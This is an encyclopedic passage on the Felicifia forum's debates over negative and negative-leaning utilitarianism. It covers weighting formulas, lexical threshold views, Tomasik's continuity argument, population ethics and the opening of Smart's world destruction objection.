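# The Felicifia forum's debates on negative utilitarianism and suffering-focused ethics

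## The forum and the positions its members held

Felicifia was an internet forum, active from late 2006 to the mid-2010s, about utilitarianism, the family of moral theories that judge an act by how much well-being results from it. Its members discussed careers, charities and the suffering of wild animals, and debated the theory itself, including how to weigh happiness against suffering. Classical utilitarians want the largest surplus of happiness over suffering, and they give equal amounts of each equal weight. Some members thought suffering counts for much more, or even that no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering.

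### From a blog to an archive

The name Felicifia comes from the felicific calculus, Jeremy Bentham's scheme for adding up pleasures and pains. According to the *Timeline of Felicifia*, Seth Baum published the first post of a personal blog by that name on 3 September 2006. In December he moved to Felicifia.com, where other people could also post. The philosopher David Pearce, who argues for abolishing suffering through biotechnology, took part from early on. By August 2008 activity had declined, and Baum was asking users what to do next. Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper set up a new forum on different software around October of that year. The threads discussed below come from that forum.

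Many of the people who wrote on Felicifia went on to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The EA Forum's reference entry, *Felicifia*, lists Toby Ord, Carl Shulman and Brian Tomasik among the contributors. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) adds Will MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried. Anthis, who posted on Felicifia as a teenager, recalls that most of the community left for social media around 2011 or 2012. The main thread on suffering opened after that, in March 2013, and received its last reply a year later. Peter Hurford, the head administrator, closed the forum to new users in October 2014. The site became inaccessible in 2018, and Louis Francini has maintained an archive of it since 2020.

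The archive covers the 2008 forum far better than the site before it. Baum handed over his files and volunteers put the old site back online, but a participant in *Felicifia*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, warned that some links were dead because the copy was incomplete. The newer forum also had few backups. In February 2012, Tomasik counted six Internet Archive captures in 2011 and none since, in *Felicifia backups*. Carey copied the database that April.

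Even the well-preserved part is incomplete. In the main thread on negative utilitarianism, Tomasik and Pablo Stafforini answer a user called Elijah on several dates between March and May 2013, but none of Elijah's own posts survive. Elijah's case is therefore known only from people who were mostly arguing against it. Elijah seems to have favoured listing the kinds of suffering bad enough to take absolute priority, since Tomasik describes the approach that way while criticising it.

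### The disputants

Tomasik wrote 1,130 posts, more than any of the other main debaters. For years he posted as Alan Dawrst, a pseudonym he also used in *Worlds of Suffering*, a 2008 interview with The Hoover Hog. The interview is dated one day after he registered on the forum. The archive shows his real name above his old posts, but replies that quote him keep the pseudonym, so "Alan Dawrst wrote" in a 2012 thread introduces Tomasik's words. He had long thought that enough happiness could in principle outweigh any suffering, but by March 2013 he was no longer sure.

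Stafforini, who posted from Oxford, was Tomasik's most persistent critic. He suspected that suffering-weighted views appealed to people because of faults in how they remember and imagine pleasure and pain. Hedonic Treader, a pseudonymous member, held that pain has finite intensity and therefore finite disvalue, and would have accepted a day in hell for a large enough reward, but would not have forced Tomasik to do the same. Arepo, another pseudonymous member, joined on the same day as Carey in October 2008 and wrote more than a thousand posts, several of which tested negative utilitarianism against awkward cases. Carey said little on this question in the threads below.

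A newcomer called Hutch most clearly stated what most of them had in common. In *The correct type of utilitarianism*, Hutch (2012) proposed judging individual acts by total pleasure minus pain across every being that can feel either. Tomasik replied that he agreed with all of it "except maybe act and maybe classical". He said his doubt about "classical" depended on the exchange rate between pain and pleasure, meaning how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Their disagreement was narrow, since neither was defending rights or denying that one person's gain can in principle offset another's loss.

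### Negative utilitarianism before the forum, and the wider family

The priority on suffering is much older than Felicifia. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that human suffering calls for help in a way that the chance to make a contented person happier does not, and he wanted public policy to minimize avoidable suffering instead of maximizing happiness. *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the Center for Reducing Suffering's reply to a 2013 essay by Ord, lists him among the defenders of such an asymmetry.

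One can also give priority to suffering without being a utilitarian. Knutsson and Vinding, who defend such views, use "suffering-focused ethics" for any position that puts reducing suffering first, whatever else it includes. One of their examples is a rule that Ohlsson proposed in 1979: nobody may benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if the result is someone else's death or unbearable suffering. This prohibition protects people from death as well as suffering, so someone who accepts it has reasons against killing that a pure minimiser of suffering lacks.

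### One formula for the competing views

A short definition in a thread started by Ubuntu, in *Utilitarianism/consequentialism*, described a negative utilitarian as someone who believes in reducing suffering. This is too broad, because classical utilitarians believe in that too. The two groups disagree only when reducing suffering has to be weighed against happiness.

Suppose that happiness and suffering share one scale, on which a unit of each is equally intense. Let H be all the happiness in an outcome and S all the suffering. Then most of the forum's positions fit into

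value = H − wS

where w is the weight on suffering. Classical utilitarianism sets w at 1. Negative-leaning utilitarianism (NLU) makes w large but finite. Tomasik (2013), in *Am I NLU or NU?*, described the negative-leaning utilitarian as a classical utilitarian who assigns very negative, but not infinitely negative, values to suffering on the level of torture. Other writers call the same position "weak" negative utilitarianism.

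Strict negative utilitarianism (NU) drops H and leaves value = −S. Contributors to the EA Forum call this "absolute" and distinguish it from a "lexical" version, in which happiness only breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering. "Lexical" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. A lexical threshold view gives absolute priority only to suffering beyond some intensity and allows milder suffering to be traded against happiness.

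The positions differ on whether to leave a world empty or create one in which a thousand people each enjoy one unit of happiness while other people suffer ten units in total. In one version, the ten units are ten mild pains of one unit each. In the other, a single person bears all ten at once. In this example, w is 200 for the negative-leaning utilitarian, and the lexical threshold is an intensity of five, with classical weighing below it.

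| View | Ten mild pains | One severe pain |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | +990: create | +990: create |
| NLU, w = 200 | −1,000: leave empty | −1,000: leave empty |
| Strict NU | −10: leave empty | −10: leave empty |
| Lexical threshold view | +990: create | leave empty |

Negative-leaning utilitarianism and strict negative utilitarianism imply the same verdicts here, so they are easy to confuse. If the happiness increases from 1,000 units to anything above 2,000, the negative-leaning utilitarian creates the world. The strict negative utilitarian still refuses, and would refuse even for a single mild pain. Someone who holds the threshold view also refuses in the severe case, however much happiness there is, but does not object in the mild case.

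No finite weight w can reproduce that last pattern, because enough happiness will always outweigh the suffering. For any w and any amount of suffering S, a world with happiness H = wS + 1 has a value of 1. A lexical view needs two numbers. It compares worlds first by the amount of suffering beyond the threshold and, only if those amounts are equal, by the balance of everything else.

Hutch wrote down two ways of doing this to show how many there were. One first counts the people whose happiness falls below a cutoff and uses total utility to break ties. The other first looks at the happiness of the worst-off person, ignoring any improvement above the cutoff, and also breaks ties by the total. Neither fits the view well as people usually mean it. The head count treats a person at −1,000 the same as a person at −10 if both are below the cutoff. The worst-off rule violates Hutch's requirement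 that the right act should not depend on how one divides up the universe. If a policy on one planet lifts its worst-off inhabitant from −20 to −10 and slightly lowers total happiness, the rule favors the policy when that planet is considered alone. But if someone on a distant planet is at −100 and both planets are considered together, the policy no longer raises the lowest level of happiness, so the rule rejects it because of the small loss in the total. Adding up all the suffering beyond the cutoff avoids both problems.

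Tomasik passed on a more extreme notation from a Facebook comment by someone called Karn. It assigns each intensity of suffering a whole number i, and the badness of k organisms suffering at that intensity is k times ω to the power i, where ω is the first infinite number. (In standard ordinal arithmetic the k has to come last, since k times ω is just ω.) This places a lexical gap at every step of the scale, so one organism suffering at intensity three is worse than any number suffering at intensity two. That is a far stronger claim than saying that torture outranks headaches.

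### What goes into S

In 2012 the forum discussed a slightly different formula. Hutch tried to write Tomasik's position as a sum over individuals that counts a being's happiness h unchanged if it is positive and multiplies it by a large number X if it is negative. (Hutch wrote −X·h for the negative case, which would turn misery into a benefit; the intended term is X·h.) Tomasik accepted this reading and suggested that the multiplier might apply only when h falls below some threshold of "really bad suffering", covering burning at the stake but perhaps not pinpricks.

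That variant has a threshold, but it is not a lexical threshold view, because enough happiness can still outweigh a severe pain. With X at 200 and the line at −5, the ten mild pains in the example count for ten units and the severe pain for 2,000, so more than 2,000 units of happiness would outweigh the severe pain. The variant also makes the weight of pain jump at the line, so that a pain of 4.9 units counts as 4.9 and a pain of 5.1 units counts as 1,020. Nothing about the two experiences seems to justify such a jump, though a weight that rises gradually with intensity would remove it.

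A second difference is that Hutch's version nets out each individual's pleasures and pains before applying the multiplier, whereas H − wS counts every pain separately in S. Hutch illustrated the problem this creates for negative utilitarians with someone who gets punched at the moment they win a million dollars. Suppose the punch is worth −10 and the money +20. If they count as one experience, the total is +10 and nobody objects. Counting them separately puts the punch in S, so a strict negative utilitarian must object to it however large the prize. Tomasik answered that it depends on what reaches awareness. If the brain combines the signals first, the person only feels +10, but if the person consciously feels both, the punch is wrong under NU. Hutch doubted that minds work so neatly, since at the same moment the winner may also be hungry, have a numb leg and resent an ex-girlfriend. This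 doubt counts against strict NU, where a trace of felt discomfort can settle the matter. It matters much less to someone who reserves the extra weight for agony, because a person in agony is fully aware of it.

The same question came up about people who enjoy pain. CosmicPariah (2012), in *Utilitarianism and Masochism*, asked whether raw pain could be bad in itself if well-adjusted masochists seek it out. Carey agreed that pain and pleasure would have no positive or negative value unless the brain labelled them that way, and Tomasik said that he did not care about pain without conscious suffering. S therefore measures felt suffering and leaves out damage signals that are not felt as suffering. Arepo pointed out that this does not solve the problem for every negative utilitarian. If masochists convert the signal into pleasure, there is no suffering to count. But if they suffer and the pleasure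 more than makes up for it, anyone who gives even a pinprick priority over happiness has to say that masochists are making a mistake. Tomasik replied that he was not "a pinprick negative utilitarian".

Hedonic Treader made the point more forcefully with a thought experiment. You learn that you are the only conscious being. You are happy on average and very much like living, but you will feel some pain now and then, and you can choose a painless, instantaneous death. Strict NU favours choosing it, since that prevents all your future suffering and affects nobody else. Hedonic Treader argued that a negative utilitarian who would decline must either abandon the theory or be inconsistent. Arepo was more cautious and thought the implication might merely put people off. The thought experiment is still a fair test of strict NU, but it doesn't refute NLU or the threshold view, since both can let a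 mostly happy life outweigh minor pains.

### Where the weight comes from

Hutch also objected to w itself. Hutch agreed that life can get much worse than it can get good, but argued that a classical utilitarian already captures this by giving terrible experiences very large negative numbers, and that anyone who still needs a multiplier has set those numbers too low. Tomasik conceded that this "may be right". He thought that people underestimate how bad severe pain is when they say how much happiness would make up for it, and he described his own weight as roughly a typical person's exchange rate, with severe pain scaled up.

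If that is all w does, the two theories are hard to tell apart. Doubling every number on the suffering scale and halving w leaves each verdict the same. The weight has an independent meaning only if there is some fact about which pleasure is as intense as which pain. Ord's definition of weak NU, as Socrethics reproduces it, uses an exchange rate between suffering and happiness, or perhaps a nonlinear function. The discussion there raises the same problem, that neither quantity has an obvious natural unit.

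Tomasik concluded that NLU "is just classical utilitarianism", because everyone has to choose the numbers, as he had. Stafforini did not accept this premise. He replied that it was an open question whether pleasures and pains have objectively matching intensities, and that if they do, every other weight is arbitrary in a way that the classical weight of 1 is not.

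## Whether happiness can outweigh extreme suffering

Tomasik started the thread "Am I NLU or NU?" on 23 March 2013 because his own judgements about suffering contradicted each other. No stay in heaven, however long, would have persuaded him to spend one day in hell. By hell he meant something like drowning in lava for a whole day while still able to feel all of it. Yet he also believed three other things, and together they imply that enough happiness would make up for that day. Tomasik listed four intuitions:

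1. Linearity: how good or bad something is grows in proportion to how long it lasts and how many minds experience it.
2. Continuity: for any intensity of suffering there is a slightly lower one that would be worse if there were enough of it.
3. Small pains are acceptable: he would put up with nausea or an alarm clock for enough extra days with a good friend.
4. No amount of happiness can outweigh a day in hell.

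His example of continuity was burning at 1,000 degrees compared with 999.9, and one of the multiples he suggested was ten. So ten days at 999.9 degrees are worse than one day at 1,000. Ten days at 999.8 are likewise worse than one at 999.9, so by linearity a hundred days at 999.8 are worse than ten at 999.9, and therefore worse than one at 1,000. Each further step of 0.1 degrees multiplies the number of days by ten. Tomasik did not say where the sequence ends, but heat starts to hurt at roughly 45 degrees Celsius, which is 9,550 steps down, so 10^9,550 days of mild pain are worse than one day of burning at 1,000 degrees.

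By the third intuition, some number of happy days, h, makes up for one day of mild pain. By linearity, h × 10^9,550 happy days make up for 10^9,550 days of mild pain. That much mild pain is worse than the day in hell, so the same happiness also outweighs the day in hell, and the fourth intuition is false. Using a multiple larger than ten would not rescue the fourth intuition, because the product of 9,550 finite numbers is still finite.

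The proof depends on two assumptions that are not on the list. The first is transitivity, which means that if each outcome in a chain is worse than the one before, the last is worse than the first. The second is that the steps do not shrink. Continuity as Tomasik worded it only requires some slightly lower intensity, so each step could be half the size of the last (0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on), and the temperature would never fall below 999.8. His fixed steps of 0.1 degrees prevent this.

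Tomasik insisted on counting minds and durations linearly. When a user called amc asked what was wrong with counting them logarithmically, Tomasik answered that the badness of a murder would then depend on how many murders there had already been, perhaps even in other universes. He found it conceivable, but "a big stretch", that a single neuron could make one pain incomparably worse than another. His attachment to small pleasures was weak, and he suspected he had it only because he already existed. He thought the "most rational" answer was to accept the day in hell in exchange for enough happiness, but he could not bring himself to do so.

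### The ways out that the forum tried

Hedonic Treader told Tomasik to drop the fourth intuition, arguing that neurons signal pain by how fast they fire, and since firing rates are finite, the badness of pain should be finite too. Tomasik replied that the signals being finite doesn't determine what value to give them. He was right, because strict negative utilitarianism can treat every pain as finitely bad and still hold that no amount of happiness outweighs it, since it gives happiness no value. Hedonic Treader's argument works only for someone who already counts happiness on the same scale as agony.

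Arepo offered a thousand years of bliss for a picosecond in hell, with the option of repeating the trade later on the same terms. A day contains 8.64 × 10^16 picoseconds, so by linearity anyone who accepts should also accept a full day in hell for about 8.6 × 10^19 years of bliss. Tomasik objected that a brain cannot have an experience in a picosecond, which is fair, since linearity is about experiences. But the length of the stay hardly mattered to him, since he also refused a thousand years of bliss for a fraction of a second in hell, which is long enough to feel. Hedonic Treader would have worked hard to get that deal, and CosmicPariah thought many people would accept the full day.

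On 2 May he suggested a threshold. Enough orgasms could make up for a headache, but nothing could make up for the brazen bull, an ancient device for roasting a person inside a bronze statue. This breaks continuity at a single point and keeps the other three intuitions. An hour later he had doubts. To avoid a day in hell, he would give up an unimaginably huge number of happy days. He would also accept a huge number of headaches, but perhaps not an unimaginably huge number of days of headache. He wrote that maybe the natural cutoff was zero after all, the line between pleasure and pain. That would preserve continuity among pains, since headaches could add up to something worse than hell. But then happiness could not make up for a headache either, which means giving up the third intuition.

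Stafforini added that anyone who accepts one threshold has no obvious reason to accept only one. Under the ω^i·k ranking that Tomasik had passed on from Facebook, every increase in intensity crosses a threshold, so the lava example contains 9,550 thresholds if each 0.1 degrees counts as a new intensity.

A year later Tomasik considered whether the smallest pains, such as a speck of dust in the eye, might not be bad at all. Ubuntu objected that mild and extreme pain differ only in amount, like a raindrop and the Pacific Ocean. Tomasik answered that the ocean is also saltier and full of plankton, and that extreme pain can cause post-traumatic stress disorder while mild pain does not. He may be right that they differ in kind, but a chain of small steps can connect things that differ in kind, so he still had to say which step he rejected.

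Negative-leaning utilitarians keep linearity, continuity and small pains, and give up the fourth intuition. For them, the amount of happiness needed to outweigh agony depends on the weight w they give to suffering. A bet of Hedonic Treader's, which partly prompted the thread, shows this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone invents a pleasure one tenth as intense as agony, and that people then use it N times for each agony, where N is in the thousands. If both last equally long, the expected happiness is 0.1 × 0.1 × N, or N/100, for each unit of suffering. The bet is worth taking if w is below N/100, which means below 10 with a thousand uses and below 50 with five thousand. Someone with a weight of 200 would need more than 20,000 uses, and no number is enough for a strict negative utilitarian or for someone who places agony beyond a lexical threshold.

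### Whether the intuition is a mistake about pleasure

Stafforini thought the continuity argument was decisive, but he mostly tried to explain why anyone would have the fourth intuition. His explanation came from Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), which compared "hedonium" and "dolorium", hypothetical computing material designed to produce as much pleasure or pain as possible per unit of energy. Shulman suggested that humans feel worse pains than pleasures because a deadly injury reduces an animal's number of offspring far more than one mating increases it, and that minds designed differently could feel much more intense pleasures.

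Stafforini argued that people arrive at an exchange rate by imagining both experiences. In his view, nobody can remember or imagine a pleasure that matches agony, because the worst human pains are far more intense than the best human pleasures. Someone who compares hell with heaven is therefore comparing agony with a much weaker pleasure, and will understandably give the agony more weight. He concluded that this judgment doesn't show whether a pleasure as intense as the agony could outweigh it.

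Tomasik replied that evolution also explains why people dislike suffering at all, and nobody takes that as a reason to stop disliking it. Stafforini agreed that an evolutionary origin does not discredit a belief, but said that this belief was discredited because it relied on unreliable memory and imagination. Evolution only explained why they were unreliable. He compared the situation to deciding how much of one food to swap for another, then learning that an earlier drink had dulled your sense of sweetness. You would revise the rate, and it would be silly to object that tastes are up to you.

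Tomasik accepted the analogy and drew the opposite conclusion: "I will be drinking that beverage for the rest of my life". His horror of extreme suffering came from his genes, and, following Paul Christiano, he was happier to keep a value with that origin than one that depended on his blood sugar. He said he would care more about dolorium even if minds that could feel both reported that hedonium was just as good as dolorium was bad. Stafforini pointed out that people also have an inborn habit of judging a past experience by its peak and its end and ignoring how long it lasted. Tomasik would presumably correct for that habit when he noticed it, whatever its origin.

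Stafforini is right that an inborn judgement can be inaccurate. But the food analogy only fits someone whose exchange rate rests on a belief about what pleasure is like. By June, Tomasik was saying that he would keep his rate even if he was wrong about that, which makes the rate a preference that no fact about pleasure can refute. This weakens the comparison of heaven and hell, which was supposed to give other people a reason to weight suffering more heavily. If Tomasik is only describing his own preference, Stafforini, who doesn't share it, can ignore the comparison.

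Living through an extreme pleasure might correct the preference or just replace it. Tomasik imagined a machine that made him feel its pleasure was worth going to hell for, and said he would see the change as a failure to preserve his goals. He thought Stafforini would say the same of a machine that inflicted an agony no pleasure seemed able to outweigh. This symmetry weakens both sides' arguments. If extreme pleasure distorts people's values, so does extreme agony, and then the testimony of torture victims can't support a high weight on suffering either.

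Elijah seems to have argued, in posts that are now lost, that a person could know hell was worse than heaven was good without knowing what heaven was like. Stafforini compared this to a boy at his school who insisted that his father earned more than Stafforini's, while admitting that he had no idea how much Stafforini's father earned. If the boy's father had been Bill Gates, the boy could have been confident, but only because he knew roughly how rich ordinary people are. Likewise, someone who has felt agony needs some idea of how good pleasure can get in order to compare the two.

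Nobody on the thread had that information, and later writers disagree about whether there is anything to know. In its *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, the Center for Reducing Suffering doubts that the best possible pleasure would be as intense as the worst possible suffering. It discusses a view of motivation on which people mostly act to satisfy needs and there may be nothing beyond complete contentment. Knutsson (2017) questioned Shulman's claims about intensity and energy but did not dispute that one could create beings capable of more pleasure and more pain than humans.

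Stafforini also distrusted the fourth intuition because it involves enormous quantities. He quoted the philosopher John Broome, who compares moral intuitions about billions of people to judging a steel suspension bridge by eye. However, *Utilitarian Exchange Rates* (2014), a guest essay on Tomasik's website, argues that if people fail to grasp huge amounts of happiness, they should fail to grasp huge amounts of suffering by about as much. Stafforini's objection also doesn't apply to Tomasik's refusal to accept a fraction of a second in hell in exchange for a thousand years of bliss, since those numbers are small.

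### Whether pain and pleasure share a scale

The debunking argument assumes that a pleasure can be as intense as a given pain. Tomasik argued that this comparison has no meaning apart from a moral judgement. He could compare the intensity of a pain and a pleasure only by asking how he would trade one for the other, which was already a moral question. He could count neurotransmitters instead, but the number would then not matter morally.

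Stafforini answered that people can say one sound is about twice as loud as another, or one colour twice as bright, without caring about either. He argued that this makes it more plausible that they can say one pain is twice as intense as another, which in turn makes it more plausible that they can compare a pain with a pleasure. He cited the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *Psychophysics* (1975) deals with how people estimate magnitudes, even across different senses. Hurford asked whether such comparisons hold only for one person, since he could not compare the pain of his jammed finger with that of Stafforini's stubbed toe. Stafforini replied that they hold between experiences, so if two people's experiences feel the same, the same ratio applies to both.

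Tomasik at first denied that one pain could be twice as intense as another. Later he said that he could make "inadequate" estimates, and finally that any two things can be compared, even an apple and a rock, given a standard of comparison. Stafforini complained, with some justification, that Tomasik kept changing his position. But Stafforini's own argument is weakest at its last step, where he compares pain with pleasure. A person can ask how much further from zero one pain is than another because both lie in the same direction. Pain and pleasure lie on opposite sides of zero, and comparing the loudness of sounds doesn't show how to match distances on the two sides.

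Moen defends something close to Stafforini's view in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, which treats the two as opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary. In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) drew on personal accounts and a small pilot study in which people ranked and compared extreme experiences. He concluded that ordinary rating scales compress the extremes and that the most intense pains are orders of magnitude worse than mild ones, and he found a similar long tail for bliss. This supports comparing pains with pains and pleasures with pleasures, but it leaves open how the intensity of pleasures compares with that of pains.

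Even if pains and pleasures have matching intensities, Stafforini can call every weight except the classical one arbitrary only if he also assumes that equal intensities matter equally. That assumption is the moral claim the two sides disagree about.

Toby Ord argued against negative-leaning utilitarianism in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, which he posted three weeks before Tomasik opened the thread. He saw no obvious natural unit for comparing happiness with suffering and could think of only two ways to put them on one scale. If the unit is moral value, one unit of each matters equally by definition, so the negative-leaning utilitarian is a classical utilitarian. If the unit is how much an experience contributes to a person's well-being, giving suffering extra weight forbids trades that are good for everyone. Suppose everybody wants to accept five units of suffering for ten units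 of happiness. Weighting suffering more than twice as heavily as happiness makes this trade wrong, even though it benefits each of them.

In his reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Magnus Vinding adds felt intensity, a third unit that Ord had left out. A negative-leaning utilitarian can then hold that suffering of a given intensity lowers well-being more than happiness of the same intensity raises it. The trades that the view forbids would no longer be good for the people involved, so Ord's objection fails. But this answer requires that felt intensity can be measured on a common scale, which Stafforini asserted and Tomasik denied. Vinding himself calls it questionable.

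### The continuity argument beyond the forum

Ord also used a continuity argument against the threshold view. He imagined a million people in extreme agony, then lowering the intensity of their pain in barely noticeable steps until each felt only a pinprick, and finally reducing the million pinpricks to one. If no step makes things infinitely better, the million agonies are only finitely many times as bad as the single pinprick. A happy year outweighs a pinprick, so enough happy years outweigh the agonies.

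Vinding objected that this argument assumes its conclusion, because representing badness with real numbers and adding them up rules out lexical views from the start. He argued that someone who defends a threshold need not call any suffering "infinitely worse" and can say only that no amount of certain other things is as bad. He added that the threshold does not have to be sharp.

This answers Ord's wording, but Tomasik's version doesn't mention infinity or measure badness with numbers. It only ranks outcomes, such as ten days of one pain being worse than one day of a slightly stronger pain. If the ranking is transitive and no amount of mild pain is worse than hell, then at least one of the 9,550 steps must have a stronger pain that no amount of the slightly milder pain is worse than. The defender can reply that it is vague which step this is, or that the two pains cannot be ranked there,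 but these replies only make the break less abrupt.

Giving up the threshold view is also difficult, because the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derived it from two premises that many people find plausible. The first is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that enough of these barely bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. He also assumed that every pair of populations can be ranked, that the ranking is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

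If some number m of tortured lives is worse than any number of barely bad ones, so is a single tortured life. Otherwise one tortured life would be no worse than some number k of barely bad lives, and m tortured lives would be no worse than m × k barely bad ones. By the second premise, for any number of good lives, some number of barely bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all of those barely bad lives, so it outweighs the good lives too.

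The continuity argument gives a reason to reject the first premise, which already contains a lexical gap. Mogensen points out that rejecting it implies that enough lives that are barely not worth living would be worse than ten billion long lives of unbroken agony. Tomasik's example, in which 10^9,550 days of mild pain are worse than hell, applies the same conclusion to a single life. One can instead reject the second premise and say that some lives are so good that they justify any number of barely bad ones. Giving up the assumption that every pair can be ranked helps little, because a weaker threshold still follows, with some larger number of tortured lives in place of one. Mogensen does not endorse the threshold view, and he doubts that Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a happy city that depends on the misery of one child, supports it, since readers may be reacting to the wrong done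 to the child. That doubt doesn't apply to Tomasik's intuition, because he would be the one spending the day in hell.

In 2025 a contributor to the EA Forum tried to make the break less arbitrary by proposing that the happiness needed to outweigh a pain grows without limit as the pain approaches the threshold, so that the jump to "no amount" comes at the end of a steep curve. The proposal is still discontinuous, because the required amount is enormous but finite just below the threshold, and no amount is enough at the threshold itself. A commenter compared a good population that includes the worst suffering happiness can still outweigh with one that is otherwise any number of times better but includes very slightly worse suffering. Under the proposal, the first is always better. Its defender later conceded being partly persuaded by such cases.

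In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued that it is worse for 100 people to boil at 199.99 degrees than for one person to boil at 200, worse still for 10,000 to boil at 199.98, and so on until the water is only mildly uncomfortable. The pseudonymous blogger added an argument about risk from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe seems better than an almost infinitely small chance of preventing one torture. If this is true in one galaxy, it should be true in each of a vast number of galaxies. With enough galaxies, the small chances add up to about one torture prevented, so preventing enough stubbed toes is better than preventing one torture.

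A commenter called Elif rejected the first step, arguing that pain comes in about five levels, because nerves and brain circuits respond differently to a minor irritation and an emergency, and that no amount of pain at one level adds up to the next. Elif accepted the implication that preventing a 10^-100 chance of one second at the highest level takes priority over preventing a certain 10^100 years at the level below. Another commenter asked what changes so much over a 0.002-degree difference in hot water to justify that. The physiology could explain why agony feels like a different kind of thing from discomfort, but not why a pain just past the line between levels should be worse than any amount of pain just short of it.

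## Creating lives, ending the world and the risk of extinction

Tomasik's day in hell would have happened to someone who already exists. But people and animals not yet born will experience most of the future's happiness and suffering, so the weight given to suffering also affects which lives it is good to create. Philosophers call this subject population ethics.

### Whether happy lives are worth creating

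In May 2013 Tomasik shared a three-line comment with emoticons that someone called Nonhuman Emancipation had left on an essay about wild animals. In the first line, ending a life got a sad face, unless it was for the benefit of the one living it. In the second, starting a new life got a sad face, and in the third, preventing one got a happy face. Tomasik did not entirely agree, but he thought this was a good way to present negative utilitarianism (NU). Many people object to NU because it seems willing to exterminate life, and the first line removes that worry. Only the third line mattered to him in practice, since the best way to prevent suffering is almost always to stop it from coming into existence.

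These three lines go further than what philosophers usually call the asymmetry. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* describes the asymmetry as the view that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy life is not good except through its effects on others. On that view, creating a happy child is in itself neutral, whereas Nonhuman Emancipation counts every new life as bad. Under strict NU, a life is neutral only if it contains no suffering, so creating almost any real life is also bad, leaving aside effects on others. Negative-leaning utilitarianism (NLU) doesn't imply the asymmetry. If suffering is weighted 200 times as heavily as happiness, for example, a life with one unit of suffering and 201 units of happiness is worth creating.

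Hedonic Treader replied by imagining a blueprint for a happy being who never suffers involuntarily. The asymmetry implies that it is irrelevant whether this being comes into existence, which Hedonic Treader thought "grossly wrong". Under strict NU, if the being chose to suffer a little, say by training for a race, that would be enough to make its creation bad, even though the being would be glad of its whole life, including the training.

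Tomasik had supported the asymmetry by observing that people want to go on living but don't feel as strongly that they would have been displeased never to have been born. Hedonic Treader called this "logically broken", since one has to exist to be displeased. That is right, but it also counts against treating nonexistence as pleasant, since nobody is there to enjoy it. Tomasik (2011) had half-jokingly done so in *Antihurt (modified negative utilitarianism)*, calling nonexistence "a pretty darn good state to be in". That thread discussed an essay by Dan Geinster, who held that the complete absence of hurt is bliss and that no pleasure can exceed it. Arepo answered that the absence of suffering might be necessary for absolute bliss without being sufficient.

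### The repugnant conclusion and Chao's average view

People who think it is good to create happy lives have a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes Derek Parfit's statement of it, which is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Classical utilitarianism implies this because it adds up everyone's happiness. Ten billion people with 100 units of happiness each have 10^12 units in total, and 10^15 people with a hundredth of a unit each have ten times as much.

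In the forum thread *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, Hedonic Treader suggested renaming the repugnant conclusion the "repugnant confusion". The argument requires the additional people to have enough happiness to outweigh all their suffering, but many readers picture miserable people packed together, breathing smog and losing their children. Hedonic Treader also noticed that the encyclopedia's diagram gave the small, happy population a larger area than the huge one. This reversed the comparison by giving the small population more total happiness, and the encyclopedia later corrected it. Stafforini added that every moral theory has implications at least as problematic, and cited a paper by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson. Arepo, who had tried to read the paper, asked what it proved, and the thread ends there. Huemer (2008) also argued, in *In Defence of Repugnance*,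 that several influences can distort the intuition against the conclusion.

The point about visualisation is good, but it doesn't help with a harder case, *The Very Repugnant Conclusion*, where misery is part of the description. The better world contains more suffering people than the happy world has inhabitants, plus a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose 20 billion people have a welfare of −1,000 each. If the barely happy people have a hundredth of a unit each, about 2.1 × 10^15 of them are enough to make this world better than Parfit's ten billion. Giving suffering a weight of 200 raises that number to about 4 × 10^17. So NLU still implies the very repugnant conclusion, though it requires more barely happy people. Strict NU avoids it, as does a lexical threshold view if the misery is severe enough.

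In *Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism*, Chao (2012) wanted to avoid the repugnant conclusion without forbidding people to have children. He proposed counting frustrated preferences instead of felt suffering, and minimising the average amount per person. This permits having a child whose expected frustration is below average. Chao also wanted to explain why painlessly killing a hermit whom nobody would miss is wrong. The hermit feels nothing, but killing him frustrates his preference to go on living.

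When rehoot posted the article on Felicifia, DanielLC suspected that Chao already believed killing the hermit was wrong and was looking for a reason. Tomasik agreed that Chao might be overfitting his theory to his intuitions, but had some sympathy for the method, since people's intuitions conflict and they can't keep all of them.

Humphrey Schneider made a stronger objection, to averaging. He cited estimates that the world had one to ten million people in 10,000 BC and 925 million undernourished people in 2010. Even if everyone in the Stone Age was hungry, at least 92 times as many people were hungry in 2010. But they were a much smaller share of the population, so by Chao's standard hunger had become a smaller problem. Schneider pointed out that, on this view, someone in the Stone Age could have improved the world by adding over 900 million hungry people and a few billion better-fed ones.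 Adding only people in agony would also lower average suffering if everyone already alive were in slightly worse agony.

### The world destruction objection

The best-known argument against NU comes from R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, a two-page reply to Popper. Ingemar Hedenius had made a similar argument in Swedish three years earlier, against his own view that some evils cannot be outweighed. Smart's argument has these steps:

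1. According to NU, one ought to do whatever leaves the least suffering.
2. A ruler is able to end all human life instantly and painlessly.
3. If the ruler does not, the people now alive will certainly suffer at least a little before they die.
4. So NU makes it the ruler's duty to end human life.
5. But doing so would be wicked.
6. So NU is mistaken.

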